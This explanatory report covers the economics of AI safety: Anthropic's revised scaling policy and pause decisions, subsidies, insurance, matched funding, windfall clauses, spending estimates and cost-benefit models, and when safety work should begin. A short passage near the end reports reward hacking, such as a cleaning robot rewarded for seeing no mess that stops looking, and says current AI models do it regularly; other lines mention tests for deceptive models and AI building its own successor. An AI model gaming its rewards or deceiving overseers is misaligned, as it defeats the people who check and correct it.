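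In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy for managing catastrophic risks that required stricter safeguards for more capable models. Anthropic said it would pause if it could not have the required safeguards ready in time. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group that often criticises large AI companies, took this to mean that if systems' abilities outgrew Anthropic's ability to control them, "they would stop building them".

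Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026, and says the change was "driven by a collective action problem". It argues that the total risk depends on every developer, so if a careful company stopped while others went ahead, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened. It now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures alone.

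Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons in its announcement of the new policy. Its models had passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. A longer laboratory study also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. The company added that governments had moved slowly, and it quoted a report in which RAND, an American research organisation, judged that protecting models against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

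Anthropic says its 2023 policy had some successes. It pushed the company to develop better filters for requests about chemical and biological weapons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months. A single company could afford these safeguards, but it may not be able to afford the ones needed for more capable models.

Anthropic still promises to delay developing and deploying highly capable models if it has a clear lead, or if every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained but Anthropic has not yet matched their protections. It makes no such promise for a close race against less careful rivals, where the risk of disaster is highest in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model.

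Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, accept that the collective action problem is real but think that dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have attracted public attention and might have led governments to act. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own policies, and they think Anthropic's own reasoning implies that it should campaign harder for regulation. Still, losing the commitment worries them less than it might, because they already thought a pause unlikely and because the old policy let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of capability without equivalent ones.

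Williams and Freund reacted negatively to the new policy at first but came to see it more favourably. They prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not keep, and they welcome Anthropic's commitment to publish a risk report on its models every three to six months. However, Anthropic still mostly judges its own progress. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, read an early draft of the policy. He told TIME that he saw a company moving into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with capabilities, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026).

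Anthropic has since revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* several times. In the July 2026 version, which it still listed as current in December, the company writes that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other situations too. On 30 November it announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened.

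A company in a race can choose to slow down, and investors don't always punish it. But the share price is weak evidence of this, because Anthropic had been on the stock market for less than two weeks, and on the same day Amodei called for laws that would also slow its competitors. The company's earlier record had also drawn criticism. Earlier in November, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and some safety researchers accuse it of pushing the whole industry towards AI that builds its own successors.

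### Public grants

A government can pay for research that would benefit the public but not the companies, such as the project that the five AI companies rejected in the earlier example because most of its benefits went to outsiders. It could also require grant recipients to publish their results so that every developer could use them.

A grant is wasted, however, if it pays for work that somebody would have done anyway. In Tsoy's model, for example, as long as the travel agencies do some safety training themselves, a subsidy to the provider leads it to do more, but the agencies then cut back by enough to leave the chatbots no safer. Subsidising the agencies would make the chatbots safer. If the provider already does all the training, the government should subsidise the provider instead. Officials therefore need to know what work each party would do without the money.

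Taxpayers also have to fund subsidies. Tsoy suggests that a government could recover part of the cost by taxing the companies that benefit. Compulsory audits and fines for accidents don't need this funding, but they reduce profits and may slow the adoption of AI. Grants also can't make developers use what researchers discover. A company in a close race may leave out even a free safeguard if it slows the product down.

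### Insurance pools

Insurance could make companies take account of losses too large for them to cover. Suppose the law required the $10 billion developer to carry $50 billion of cover. With a 1% annual risk of an accident at least that large, a fair premium would be $500 million a year. The developer would then have a reason to pay $300 million a year for research that removed the risk, provided its insurer noticed the improvement and lowered the premium.

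An insurer may also pay for the research. If one insurer covered all five AI companies, a discovery that made accidents rarer would reduce claims from all of them. Research that returned $0.40 per dollar to one company could return $2 across all five. If the companies were also liable for harm to outsiders, the insurer would save on those claims too, and even the project the companies had rejected could be worth funding.

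Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, recommends something similar. He would prefer a single specialised insurer to cover a few major developers for the catastrophic accidents that policies usually exclude. Ideally, it would be a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. He doubts this would happen without a legal requirement. The law would also have to bar developers from meeting the requirement with a "pure captive", an insurer owned by the company it insures.

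Insurance creates moral hazard, because a company that will not bear the full cost of an accident has less reason to prevent it. Insurers respond by inspecting their customers, charging riskier ones more or leaving part of each loss with the customer. Trout judges insurance by whether these efforts reduce harm by more than moral hazard increases it. Insurers in other industries have sometimes failed this test, some by charging too little to win business and others by encouraging customers to tick boxes or hide information. Frontier AI would be particularly hard to price because there are no past catastrophes from which to calculate the odds. Insurers also could not pay claims after human extinction.

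### Matched funding

For risks too large to insure, Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposed that developers pay the government a fee before each large training run, with higher fees for runs estimated to be riskier. To set the fee, the government would survey independent experts and developers and pay them under a scoring rule designed to reward honest answers. It could ignore a developer's own answers when calculating that developer's fee.

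The government would then use the fees to add to what developers contribute to safety research. Under the formula that Trout recommends, which Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl published in 2019, the total that a project receives is the square of the sum of the square roots of the private contributions:

F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

In each of these examples, companies contribute $5 million between them:

| Private contributions | Project receives | Public top-up |
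|---|---|---|
| One company gives $5 million | $5 million | $0 |
| One gives $4 million, another $1 million | $9 million | $4 million |
| Five companies give $1 million each | $25 million | $20 million |

Most of the public money therefore goes to projects that several developers find useful, as one would expect of a public good. The public money also changes each company's incentives. When five companies contribute equally, an extra dollar from one of them adds about $5 to the project. If each dollar of research is worth $0.40 to that company, its extra dollar brings it $2 of benefit, so it gains more by contributing than by free-riding. It will keep contributing until another dollar of research is worth only $0.20 to it. At that point, another dollar of research is worth $1 to the five companies together, so their combined marginal benefit equals the marginal cost, as Samuelson's condition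 requires.

The formula is easy to cheat. A company that gave $5 million through five subsidiaries posing as independent donors would get the full $20 million top-up for its favourite project. Companies could also agree to support one another's projects just to get the public money. Trout recognises both dangers and wants defences against them.

The formula counts only what the research is worth to the contributors, so developers would still ignore a project that mainly protected outsiders, unless it reduced the developers' own fees. Much therefore depends on how accurately the survey measures the risks. If the experts overlooked a danger, developers would have little reason to fund research on it, however generous the matching. Successful projects could also need more public money than the fees raised, and smaller top-ups would weaken the incentive to contribute. Trout considers the theory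 sound but calls for more tests of the survey method and the matching.

### Windfall commitments

A windfall clause is a promise by AI companies to give away much of any extremely large profits they make. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed it in 2020 mainly as a way to share the gains from AI. Bova and colleagues added it to the race model and found that it could also make the race safer, because losing matters less when the winner has to give most of the prize to causes that the losers value too.

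In the earlier race, the leader had an advantage of 0.2, the enmity was 0.8 and the chance of disaster was 75%. Suppose all the companies have promised to give away 80% of the winnings, and they value a dollar given to the chosen causes at 80 cents. In the model, this lowers the enmity to about 0.19. The leader can then choose complete safety without fear that its rival will overtake it. The expected value of the race rises from 0.25 to 0.84 for the leader and from 0.05 to 0.68 for the rival. A promise to give away half would reduce the chance of disaster only to 55%.

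Bova and colleagues find that companies gain most from such an agreement when the race is most dangerous, and that they often still gain if they join after a leader has emerged. The clause could take effect only once every competitor had signed, so that no company could benefit from a safer race without making the promise.

The promise would reduce the danger only if the companies saw some value in the causes they donated to, however much they gave away. Enforcement is also doubtful, because a company that had won so large a prize might be powerful enough to obstruct the courts. Bova and colleagues reply that companies have a lot to gain from finding a way to make the promise binding. Even a binding promise would bring in no money until a company had won the race, which is too late to pay for the research that would have made the winning system safe.

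## How much is spent on AI safety, and how much would be worth spending?

AI companies don't report what they spend on safety, so nobody can give a full total. The best-documented part is philanthropy. Six large funders gave about $535 million between them in 2025 and expected to give about $1.75 billion in 2026:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Main weakness of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
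| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | The 2025 figure leaves out grants it did not make public |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Includes money that other donors gave on its advice |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | A guess at one part of a larger budget |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million | The 2026 figure may include other causes, such as animal welfare |
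| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Most of its grants concern AI, but not all |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Leaves out its much broader work on AI |

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, supplied three-quarters of the 2025 funding. It gets most of its funds from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

The 2026 figures are less certain. Longview's running total of grants rose from $89 million to $266 million in the first half of the year, and the $350 million estimate depends on the second half matching that increase. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, plans to give away $1 billion across all its causes. Only part of that will go to what it calls AI resilience, which includes biosecurity and cybersecurity.

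Some of the money pays for things other than research. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who finances the Survival and Flourishing Fund, counts liability laws and speed limits for AI among his priorities.

Adding up what each funder gives can also count the same dollar twice. Coefficient Giving has supported BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that began making its own grants in 2026. If Coefficient gave BlueDot $1 million and BlueDot passed it on to researchers, the two funders' grants would add up to $2 million, but the researchers would receive only $1 million.

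Figures for government spending are less complete. In 2023 the British government announced an initial £100 million for the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, which tests models as well as doing research. The US National Science Foundation has offered $20 million in grants for AI safety research. Neither sum is a current annual budget. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley call the US grants a promising step. Their estimate that the world spends less than $100 million a year on reducing catastrophic risk from AI is now well out of date, since Coefficient Giving alone gave four times as much in 2025.

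### What companies spend

Epoch AI, a research group, has broken down the costs of Anthropic and two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, into computing for research and development, other computing, staff, and everything else. None of these categories separates safety from capability research. Anthropic's own projections for 2025 showed revenue of $4.5 billion and an operating loss of $5.2 billion before depreciation, which implies costs of about $9.7 billion. That is about 18 times what the six philanthropic funders gave, but the accounts don't show how much of it went to safety.

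Anthropic estimated that safety research took about 6% of its research and development computing power between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to a Chinese-language news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) ("Claude already leads 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development"). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public should be able to see how AI developers divide their computing power between different uses.

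Anthropic considers the 6% conservative because it excludes work that improves both safety and capability, as well as the computing power used to run safety filters on Anthropic's products. IT之家 also reports the company as saying that safety research usually needs much less computing than training a frontier model. An interpretability team may spend most of its budget on salaries, so safety research could use 6% of the computing but employ a larger share of the staff. One week may also not be typical, especially if a big training run started or finished during it.

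Even when computing use is measured well, safety's share depends on what counts as safety and which total it is divided by. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example of a disclosure in which a company uses 64% of its computing for capability research, 4% for other research, such as safety, and 4% for safety filters. Most of the rest serves customers. If all the other research is safety research, safety takes 4% of the company's total computing, or about 6% of its research computing. Counting the filters as well raises its share of the total to 8%. Two companies that use their computing identically could therefore report different safety shares.

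People also disagree about where to draw the line between safety and capability research. Westover and Sheffield (2026) argue in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* that regulators should classify doubtful work as capability research, because companies would otherwise relabel capability work as safety work. That is sensible for a rule meant to limit capability research, but it would make safety's share of spending look smaller than a broader definition of safety would.

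Safety's share of research can also be measured by counting publications. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) found that safety's share of Anthropic's published research had fallen steadily. This may be because the company's product teams started to publish more, rather than because it does proportionately less safety research. None of these shares can represent the whole industry, since even OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate.

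### The value of a statistical life

To decide how much safety is worth, economists start with what people pay to avoid small risks. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million, and removing the risk would prevent one death on average. Economists call that $10 million the value of a statistical life. It does not mean that anyone would accept $10 million to die, and it may not hold for large risks.

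Shulman and Thornley describe two ways to estimate the value of a statistical life. Researchers can ask people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death, or observe what people do, such as how much they spend on smoke alarms and how much extra they earn in dangerous jobs. US agencies rely mainly on wage data, while European ones tend to use surveys. The US Department of Transportation's main estimate for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

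In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones applies this method to AI, valuing a life at $10 million. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 to each person (1% × $10 million), which is more than annual US GDP per person, about $85,000. If the danger comes once in the next 10 or 20 years, people could spread the payment over that time, at 5% to 10% of their income a year.

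Those percentages assume that the money removes the whole risk, so Jones needs a model of how much the money would reduce it. He assumes that companies will develop AI anyway, and leaves aside how much risk its benefits could justify, which an earlier paper addresses.

### Deriving the 1.8%

In the model, a typical person has income y, spends x on reducing the risk and consumes the rest, c = y − x. Consumption gives a benefit u(c). The chance of extinction is δ(x), which falls as x rises. If humanity survives, the person also gets the rest of their life, worth V. The factor β makes that future benefit count for slightly less than a present one. The best x is the one that maximises

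u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x))βV

At that point, moving one more dollar from consumption to safety would bring no gain:

u′(c) = −δ′(x)βV

The left side is the benefit lost by consuming one dollar less, and the right side is the benefit gained by spending that dollar to lower the risk. The minus sign is needed because δ′(x), the change in risk, is negative.

Now let s = x/y be the share of income that goes to safety. What people spend on safety relative to what they consume is then x/c = s/(1 − s). Multiplying both sides of the equation by x and dividing by c × u′(c) gives

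s/(1 − s) = η × δ × v

The elasticity, η = −δ′(x)x/δ(x), is the percentage by which the risk, δ, falls when spending, x, rises by 1%. The value of the rest of a person's life, measured in years of consumption, is v = βV/(u′(c)c).

Jones suggests cautious values for all three. He thinks it plausible that 1% more spending would reduce the risk by at least 0.01%, so η is 0.01. He takes the risk to be 1%. Average US consumption was about $56,000 a year in 2023, so a life worth $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption. The product is

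0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

Since s is small, s/(1 − s) is almost the same as s, and the answer is about 1.8% of GDP, or about $500 billion a year for the United States.

The three numbers differ in reliability. The 180 is based on many studies of wages and prices, although they concern much smaller risks. The 1% is a benchmark chosen from widely varying estimates. The 0.01 is only Jones's judgement of what seems plausible, and the answer is proportional to it.

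### The risk function and the 15.8%

The elasticity would also change as spending rose, because the best projects would get funding first. For a fuller calculation, Jones uses this risk function:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, and φ is the part of it that money can remove. N is the number of people and α sets how quickly their spending works. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1% and φ is one half, so no budget could bring the risk below 0.5%. Jones chooses α so that spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. A second year's GDP would remove half of what was left:

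| Total spending | Remaining risk |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00% |
| One year's GDP | 0.75% |
| Two years' GDP | 0.625% |
| Unlimited | 0.50% |

With ten years to prepare, Jones calculates that the best spending is 15.8% of GDP a year, which would reduce the risk to 0.67%. He then changes one assumption at a time:

| Change from the baseline | Best spending, as a share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
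| None | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only 20% of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| People also care about one future generation | 29.5% |

The best budget can shrink when spending becomes more effective. If spending a year's GDP would remove 80% of the removable risk instead of 50%, the best share of GDP to spend falls from 15.8% to 12.5%, because there is soon little risk left to remove.

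Jones also ran 10 million simulations that drew the uncertain numbers at random. For example, the initial risk ranged from 0% to 2%, and the share that spending could remove ranged from none to all of it. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the simulations and zero in the other third. Allowing an initial risk of up to 10% raised the average to 20.7%. But the average is not necessarily the best budget for a government that doesn't know which of these cases it faces.

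The best spending is zero when even the first dollar buys too little safety. Jones gives an approximate test for this. Let ξ be the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, T the number of years of spending, and W the value of removing all of that risk, measured in years of GDP. Spending nothing is best if

ξ × T × W < 1

In the baseline, ξ is 0.5, T is 10 and W is 0.6, so their product is 3. If the money were only a fifth as effective, the product would be 0.6 and the best budget would be zero. The best budget would also be zero if the initial risk were 0.1% instead of 1%.

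### A problem with the units

The 15.8% looks too high on Jones's own assumptions, under which removing all of the removable risk is worth 60% of one year's GDP. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years would remove only two-thirds of that risk, a benefit worth about 40% of a year's GDP. It would cost 158% of a year's GDP, about four times the benefit.

The reason appears to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 version of the paper. The model compares ten years of risk reduction with the cost of one year's spending. The test for zero spending has the same fault, since ten years of spending bring ten times the benefit but also cost ten times as much. Without the factor T, the baseline gives 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, which is below 1, so the best budget would be zero.

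Calculating in dollars gives the same result. Spending a year's GDP would cost each American about $85,000. In the baseline, that spending lowers the risk by 0.25 percentage points, which is worth only $25,000 per person even at the full $10 million per life. The simulations use the same model, so their averages are probably too high as well.

At an initial risk of 5%, the corrected test gives 1.5, so some spending on safety is still worthwhile. The 1.8% estimate falls to 0.18% of GDP a year, or about $50 billion for the United States, because over a ten-year period, a life is worth about 18 periods of consumption instead of 180. That is still more than 90 times what the six philanthropic funders gave in 2025, but the estimate depends on the assumed elasticity of 0.01.

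### The comparison with Covid-19

Jones also supports large spending by comparing AI risk with the Covid-19 pandemic. Faced with a mortality risk of about 0.3%, the United States gave up about 4% of GDP, mostly because people limited their economic activity. If the risk from AI is at least as large, he argues, a similar effort could be worthwhile.

He says the comparison has many limitations. The pandemic was fairly short, and there is little reason to think that 4% was the right amount. In earlier work, Jones and two colleagues assumed a mortality rate of 0.44% and estimated that Americans would have been willing to give up 28% of a year's GDP to avoid the pandemic. Actual losses during an emergency are therefore a poor guide to the best amount to spend, and could as easily be too low as too high.

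The Covid losses were also very different from a research budget, because they came from closed restaurants and cancelled journeys. They were more like the losses from a safety requirement or a delay. Jones's x likewise stands for anything people give up to lower the risk. Even a correct estimate of x would not be a budget for AI safety research, because part of it might be better spent on inspections, secure data centres or vaccines.

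### Cost-benefit analysis without future generations

Shulman and Thornley argue that governments should assess spending on preventing catastrophes with the cost-benefit analysis they already apply to road safety and pollution, and that this alone would justify spending far more. Philosophers who worry about human extinction often stress the enormous number of people who might live in the future, but Shulman and Thornley think this is a poor basis for government policy. Many people don't share the premise, and taking it seriously could require the present generation to make extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in risk, which voters would not accept.

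They consider a ten-year programme against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, which they expect to cost the US government less than $400 billion. It includes new vaccines, better monitoring of pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They assume that it would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points over the decade. The calculation then runs as follows:

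1. The world has fewer than 9 billion people, so each American's risk of death falls by at least 5/9 of 0.1 points, or about 0.055 points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, that saves about 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the Transportation Department's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If all the benefit comes after ten years and the government discounts it by 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

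The benefit exceeds the cost by more than half. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans alive today, and that share alone exceeds the cost. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic. With that figure, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

Their other values are cautious, but they have little support for the most important one, the 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk. To defend it, they ask the reader to imagine a large set of worlds that fit what we know about ours, and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. This makes the claim easier to picture but doesn't provide evidence for it. The programme would break even at a reduction of about 0.06 points, so the result still holds if their estimate is somewhat too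 high, but not if it is much too high.

The calculation is also limited evidence about AI, because the programme could pass the test on its vaccines and pathogen monitoring even if its AI research achieved nothing. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of the programme, or $1 billion a year. The six philanthropic funders expected to give more than that in 2026.

### Survey guesses and unknown effectiveness

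No AI system has caused a catastrophe on this scale, so nobody can calculate the risk from past frequencies. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Shulman and Thornley note that small changes in wording also produced implausibly different answers in an earlier survey. Researchers who know how to build AI systems are also not necessarily good at forecasting how those systems will affect civilisation.

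Weak evidence for a 5% risk doesn't show that the risk is close to zero. A government that spent nothing until it had a reliable estimate would be acting as if the risk were very low. Shulman and Thornley reply that their conclusion often requires only that the risk be above some low value.

The benefit of safety spending also depends on how much it reduces the risk, more than on how large the risk is. A 10% risk that no research could reduce would justify no research spending, while a cheap safeguard that could halve a 0.5% risk would be an excellent investment. Shulman and Thornley's dollar calculation uses only the reduction in risk. The total risk matters mainly because it limits how large that reduction could be.

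The more serious objection is therefore that we don't know how effective the spending is. Researchers can measure whether a filter blocks dangerous requests or a test detects a deceptive model, but they can't observe how many catastrophes this prevents. In Jones's risk function, safety also improves smoothly as spending rises, whereas actual research may produce nothing for years and then solve an important problem, or never solve it.

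The two papers assume very different effectiveness for safety spending, and neither bases its assumption on a measurement. In Jones's baseline, the first $1 billion lowers the chance of extinction by about 1 in 8 million. Shulman and Thornley's programme lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by an average of 1 in 400,000 for each $1 billion, about 20 times as much. Some of the difference is because Shulman and Thornley count catastrophes that humanity could survive, and include nuclear war and pandemics.

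At $10 million per life, $1 billion is worth spending if it saves 100 Americans on average. If a disaster would kill everyone, lowering its chance by about 1 in 3.3 million would achieve this. The effectiveness in Jones's baseline is below this threshold, while the effectiveness Shulman and Thornley assume is well above it. No experiment could detect a change that small, so a funder has to judge whether a project addresses a likely cause of disaster and whether anyone would use the result.

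### What the next dollar buys

More money may do little good even if a programme has been very successful. A decision to expand the budget should depend on the marginal value of spending, which is what one more dollar would achieve, rather than the average value, which is the total benefit divided by the total cost. If the first $1 billion prevented 1,000 deaths and the second prevented 50, the average would be 525 deaths prevented per billion. A funder who relied on that average might spend a third billion and save very few people.

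Shulman and Thornley give two reasons to expect the marginal value of spending to fall steeply. The best projects tend to get money first, and projects can make one another less useful. For example, suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak would destroy civilisation, so the total risk is 1%. Safer laboratories that halved the first chance would remove 0.5 percentage points of risk. A monitoring system that halved the second would also remove 0.5 points on its own, but only 0.25 points if the laboratories were already safer.

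The argument that AI safety has easy projects left to fund dates from a time when its proponents believed the world was spending less than $100 million a year on catastrophic risk from AI. Philanthropy has grown since then, so funders may already have paid for some of the easiest projects. But more capable AI systems can create new dangers, and with them new projects that nobody could have funded earlier, so the marginal value of research can rise again.

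The number of trained researchers also limits how much money can be spent well. A budget of $50 billion a year would pay for 100,000 researchers at $500,000 each, including their computing, which is far more than the field could train in a few years. Researchers' time and chips are private goods, so a sudden increase in funding could mostly raise salaries and prices, or pay for weak projects. It could also draw people away from other useful work.

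Funders may have too few staff to keep up with the money they expect to give. Coefficient Giving had about 70 people working on AI safety grants in 2026, or roughly one for every $14 million it expected to give. Longview had 13, or one for every $27 million. The OpenAI Foundation had two people for an expected $250 million. A small staff can make a few large grants well but can't look closely at hundreds of small research proposals.

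These limits apply less to other ways of reducing the risk. A national system that checks waterways and wastewater for new pathogens could help against a pandemic engineered with AI. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that such a system would cost the United States $18.4 billion to build and $10.4 billion a year to run. It could therefore use several times the expected 2026 budget of all six philanthropic funders, and it would not need any alignment researchers.

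## Is it too early to spend heavily on AI safety?

Safety researchers take years to train, so a funder who waits until dangerous AI systems exist may find nobody to hire, but starting too soon may mean paying for work that nobody ever uses. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The analogy implies that the problem is still far off, and that people closer to it will understand it better than we can.

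One can argue for waiting even if the danger is only decades away. Early researchers may study the wrong systems. Someone who set out in 2005 to make future AI safe could easily have worked on programs with hand-written rules, whereas most current models learn from data. Later researchers will also have better tools, and the money can earn interest in the meantime. At a return of 3% a year above inflation, $1 million invested today would pay for about $1.8 million of research in 20 years.

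The computer scientist Stuart Russell answered Ng with another Mars analogy, comparing AI development to a plan to move the whole human race there without considering what people would breathe when they arrived. On this view, people should plan for air before the launch, however long the flight takes.

Ng's objection is now partly out of date. Companies already add safeguards because their models might help novices develop biological weapons, so research on that danger is hardly premature. The objection is stronger against research meant for systems far more capable than today's.

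### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, make a more developed argument for expecting gradual change in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet and expect it to transform society, but they reject the idea of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. By "normal" they do not mean mundane or predictable, a misreading they corrected in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025).

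Narayanan and Kapoor reason from how earlier technologies spread. Physicists discovered the principles of electromagnetism, engineers turned them into products, and factories and households then had to buy the products and reorganise around them. AI capabilities can likewise improve quickly in the laboratory while affecting the economy slowly. If so, governments can watch how AI systems fail in hospitals and banks, and pay for research as problems appear. Their policy advice prioritises resilience, meaning a society's ability to absorb many kinds of failure, over measures that assume superintelligence.

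In the latest restatement, a keynote talk at a machine learning conference in Seoul titled *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defends the framework "unless and until there is some future discontinuity". His example of a discontinuity is recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI helps to build a better one. He takes the possibility seriously but isn't very worried about it, and he argues that no milestone in a laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work.

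He may well be right about jobs, but slow adoption offers less protection when a single user can do the damage, as with an engineered pathogen. It also wouldn't hold back an AI system working on its own successor inside a developer's data centre, because that work needs no customers. Whether heavy spending is premature therefore depends greatly on how likely self-improvement is and how soon it could happen. Narayanan and Kapoor say it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years.

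### Toby Ord on the timing of work

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. In 2014 Toby Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, asked when an hour of work against it does the most good. Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, found one consideration that favours later work and four that favour earlier work:

| Consideration | Reason | When work is worth more |
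|---|---|---|
| Nearsightedness | People see distant dangers poorly and may work on the wrong one | Later |
| Course setting | The sooner a field corrects its direction, the less effort it wastes | Earlier |
| Self-improvement | A skill or a well-run organisation pays off for longer | Earlier |
| Growth | Recruits find more recruits, and invested money earns a return | Earlier |
| Serial depth | Some research has stages that must follow one another | Earlier |

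The argument from nearsightedness is a more careful version of Ng's objection. A researcher who spends ten years on the safety of self-improving AI may discover that another danger was greater, that regulation mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

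Ord also thought that work to build up the field or improve its direction could be worth ten times as much if done early. An hour spent recruiting might produce a hundred hours of work in later years. But that gain depends heavily on how far away the danger is. A field of 100 researchers growing by 20% a year without levelling off would have 173 after 3 years, 619 after 10 and about 3,800 after 20. Recruiting is therefore very valuable against a distant danger but only modestly valuable against one three years away. Ord also warned that a field that grows too fast can lose its values or collapse.

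Ord was least certain about serial depth. A large team can't start the second stage of a project before anyone has finished the first, so hiring more people at the last minute doesn't fully make up for a late start. But the examples he knew from business suggested that work done in stages needed a head start of a couple of years at most, and he could not say how much this mattered compared with the effort wasted by working on the wrong problem.

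In 2014 Ord relied on a survey of 174 experts. The median date by which they gave roughly human-level AI a 50% chance was 2040, or 2050 among leading researchers. Since that left 25 to 35 years, he recommended spending the first decade mostly on course setting, training and recruitment, and doing more research on specific risks in later decades. That first decade ended in 2024, so anyone who accepted his analysis and still expected human-level AI in 2040 should by now be moving money towards direct research.

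He allowed for some direct research even in the first decade, because it can show whether a risk is credible and can attract academics who would ignore a purely abstract worry.

The history of the field gives some idea of how much early safety work suffered because researchers couldn't foresee later AI systems. In 2016 Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, and five co-authors published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which used a cleaning robot as its main example. If a designer rewards the robot for seeing no mess, it may stop looking. Researchers call this reward hacking, and AI models quite unlike a cleaning robot now do it regularly. Early work on learning from human feedback was also later used to train chatbots.

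Agent foundations, the most theoretical branch, did less well and had almost vanished from published safety research by 2025. Its decline does not prove the theory wrong, and three cases are not a fair sample. Still, the 2016 paper lasted because it described a general problem that did not depend on the design of one machine.

### A programme that takes eight years

Consider a research programme with eight steps. Each takes a year and needs the results of the one before, and only the finished programme makes advanced AI safer. Hiring eight times as many people would not get it done in a year. The table shows what happens if dangerous AI arrives in 3, 10 or 20 years:

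| AI arrives in | Latest useful start | If work starts now | If work starts in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | Five years ago | Three steps done | Nothing done |
| 10 years | In two years | Finished two years early | Five steps done |
| 20 years | In 12 years | Finished 12 years early | Finished seven years early |

Deciding when to start is harder for a funder who thinks the three dates equally likely than for one who knows the date. A programme that starts now has a two-in-three chance of finishing in time. Starting in two years gives the same chance but leaves no slack, and waiting five years reduces it to one in three.

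Waiting also lets the funder learn more about the problem. But a five-year wait halves the chance of finishing in time, so it makes sense only if it more than doubles the chance that the programme addresses the right problem. Ord's 2014 estimate was a factor of ten, which would be more than enough, but he was comparing work done then with work done decades later. Five years would probably provide only part of that hindsight. The funder may also learn more by starting the programme than by waiting, because its first steps may be the best way to find out which problem matters.

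The example is harsh in treating three completed steps out of eight as worthless, since real programmes usually produce something useful along the way.

### The forecasts in late 2026

Forecasts near 2040 have been common for more than a decade. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) reports that the forecasting site Metaculus then gave even odds of artificial general intelligence by 2041. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, had just moved her median date for AI that transforms the world from 2050 to 2040. The researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as his median for full automation in a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November 2026.

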